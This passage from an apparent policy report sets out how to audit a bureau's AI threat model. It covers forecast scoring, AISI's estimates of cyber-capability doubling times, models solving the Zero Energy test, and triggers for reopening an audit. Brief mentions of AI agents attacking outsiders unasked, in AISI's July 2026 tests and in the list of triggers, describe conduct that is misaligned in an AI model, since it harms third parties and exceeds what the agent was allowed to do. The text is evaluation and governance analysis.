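Before each check, the Bureau's staff and the auditors should separately write down what they expect to happen and the probability they give it. Afterwards, they can grade the forecasts by Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

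Suppose the Bureau is 90% sure that a new trial will find a rise of less than 0.5 points for novices, and 80% sure that a larger token budget won't improve the model's scores. The first prediction comes true and scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The second fails and scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 the Bureau would have got by saying 50% both times. Two forecasts are far too few to judge the Bureau by, but after 20 or 30 the auditors could tell which kinds of assumption it tends to be overconfident about.

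To its credit, AISI has made at least one prediction that was clear enough to be proved wrong. It expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Engadget quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports a similar remark by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that nobody had expected a model to pass before 2027.

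How bad this miss was depends on how sure AISI had been. A 60% forecast would score 0.36, and the miss could easily be bad luck. A 95% forecast would score 0.90, and AISI would have good reason to distrust the reasoning behind it. Without a stated probability, an auditor can't tell these cases apart.

The direction of forecast errors is also informative. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though AISI revised its forecasts upward throughout the year. Random errors would fall on both sides, so a forecaster who is still too low after each correction is probably relying on an assumption that biases the estimates downward.

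Brier scores are nearly useless for judging forecasts of the disasters themselves. Suppose the true chance of a particular kind of attack is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, which is ten times too low. In a year without an attack, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001 (lower is better), so the forecaster who is wrong gets the better score. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an attack, in which case that forecaster will get the better score every year.

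The remedy is to score forecasts about the steps that lead to a disaster, because those steps produce results within months and nobody can wait to see whether a novice starts an epidemic. For example, a trial can show whether novices can keep cells alive, and the staff can predict beforehand how many will succeed. When the designers of the 2025 laboratory trial made such forecasts, they found that they had misjudged which steps were hard. Good forecasts about the steps still don't prove that the Bureau has combined the steps correctly.

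### Decide when to reopen the audit

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) estimates of cyber progress are the best public evidence on how long an audit stays valid. In December 2025, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It described this as "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so progress might be faster. People can easily drop that qualification when they copy the number into a plan.

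AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, based on the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. To check whether the estimate depended on any one model, AISI left out each in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate data on software tasks implied 4.2 months. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

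Leaving out one model at a time checks past results against one another, so it can't establish whether the next model will fit the pattern. AISI's tests were also becoming too easy to measure further improvement. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, even with a tight token limit.

If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table shows how much it would grow between reviews.

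| Time between reviews | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 8 times |

If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly audits. An evaluator that used the eight-month estimate in November 2025 to schedule its next review after one doubling would have chosen July 2026, the month in which AISI's agents attacked outsiders. At 4.7 months per doubling, task lengths would have more than tripled by then.

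The Bureau should give each entry its own review date, because an eightfold increase in task length isn't an eightfold increase in danger, and cyber trends are weak evidence of how quickly novices learn to grow cells. Entries about what agents can do might need a review every three or four months, while a yearly review may be enough for the entry on the number of trained groups.

A timetable also can't deal with sudden jumps. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. So the Bureau also needs a list of events that reopen the audit at once:

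- A model does much better on a test than the Bureau predicted, or reaches the top of its scale.
- An agent attacks someone unasked, or nearly does, in any evaluator's or developer's tests.
- A barrier in the register weakens, for example because a large supplier stops screening orders.
- People can download a model that matches the closed one the Bureau assessed.
- A member of staff objects in writing to an entry, and its owner can't answer.

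A developer can improve a model without changing its name, so the Bureau should repeat a few key tests on updated versions instead of reviewing capabilities only when a new model is released. When AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, the later one completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The trigger for open models gives some assumptions an approximate expiry date. AISI found that two leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If "low" depends on a developer's filters blocking dangerous requests, the Bureau should expect that protection to lose much of its value within about that time, at least for hacking. By then, attackers will be able to use an equally capable open model without the filters.

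After the result of the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. The centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But the centre's Peter Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. A trigger for reassessment works best when, as here, it prompts people to look again without presuming what they will find.

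When a trigger occurs, the Bureau should mark the affected entry as under review, and should mark the verdict the same way if that entry could change it. Withdrawing a "low" verdict whenever a company releases a model would leave ministers with no advice for much of the year.

### Cost, delay and box-ticking

A small institute could reasonably object that an audit takes up time its virologists would otherwise spend testing models. The ranking is the main way to limit that time, since only two of the Bureau's six entries could change the verdict by themselves, and a few conversations with intelligence officials might settle one of those two. New trials are expensive, but the Bureau would need to replace a trial that used last year's models even without an audit.

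Delay is harder to deal with. The bioterrorism review took 25 months, and a capability that doubles every four months would grow about 76-fold in that time. An audit also can't fit into the few weeks before a model's release. The Bureau should therefore have its threat model audited between releases. It should then use the current register to interpret each new result, and reopen only the entries the new model affects. If an entry is still open when the minister needs an answer, the Bureau should give its verdict and say which entry is open.

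Even a timely audit does not produce new tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the test "was solved the first time we used it", according to a quote in The Jakarta Post. An auditor may therefore find that an assumption is out of date long before anyone has a good way to replace it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing companies could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and the same could easily happen to an audit of a threat model. The register might grow to 200 entries, each marked "reviewed, no change". Owners might choose overturning conditions that will never occur. The numbers in the ranking could also make guesses look like measurements, which would leave ministers more confident than before the audit.

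Keeping the register to a couple of pages would help, as would making the auditors name the entry they think is most likely to be wrong. The Bureau should also publish how many entries it has changed since the last audit, alongside its scores for predictions. If test results keep surprising the Bureau but no entry ever changes, the audit isn't working.
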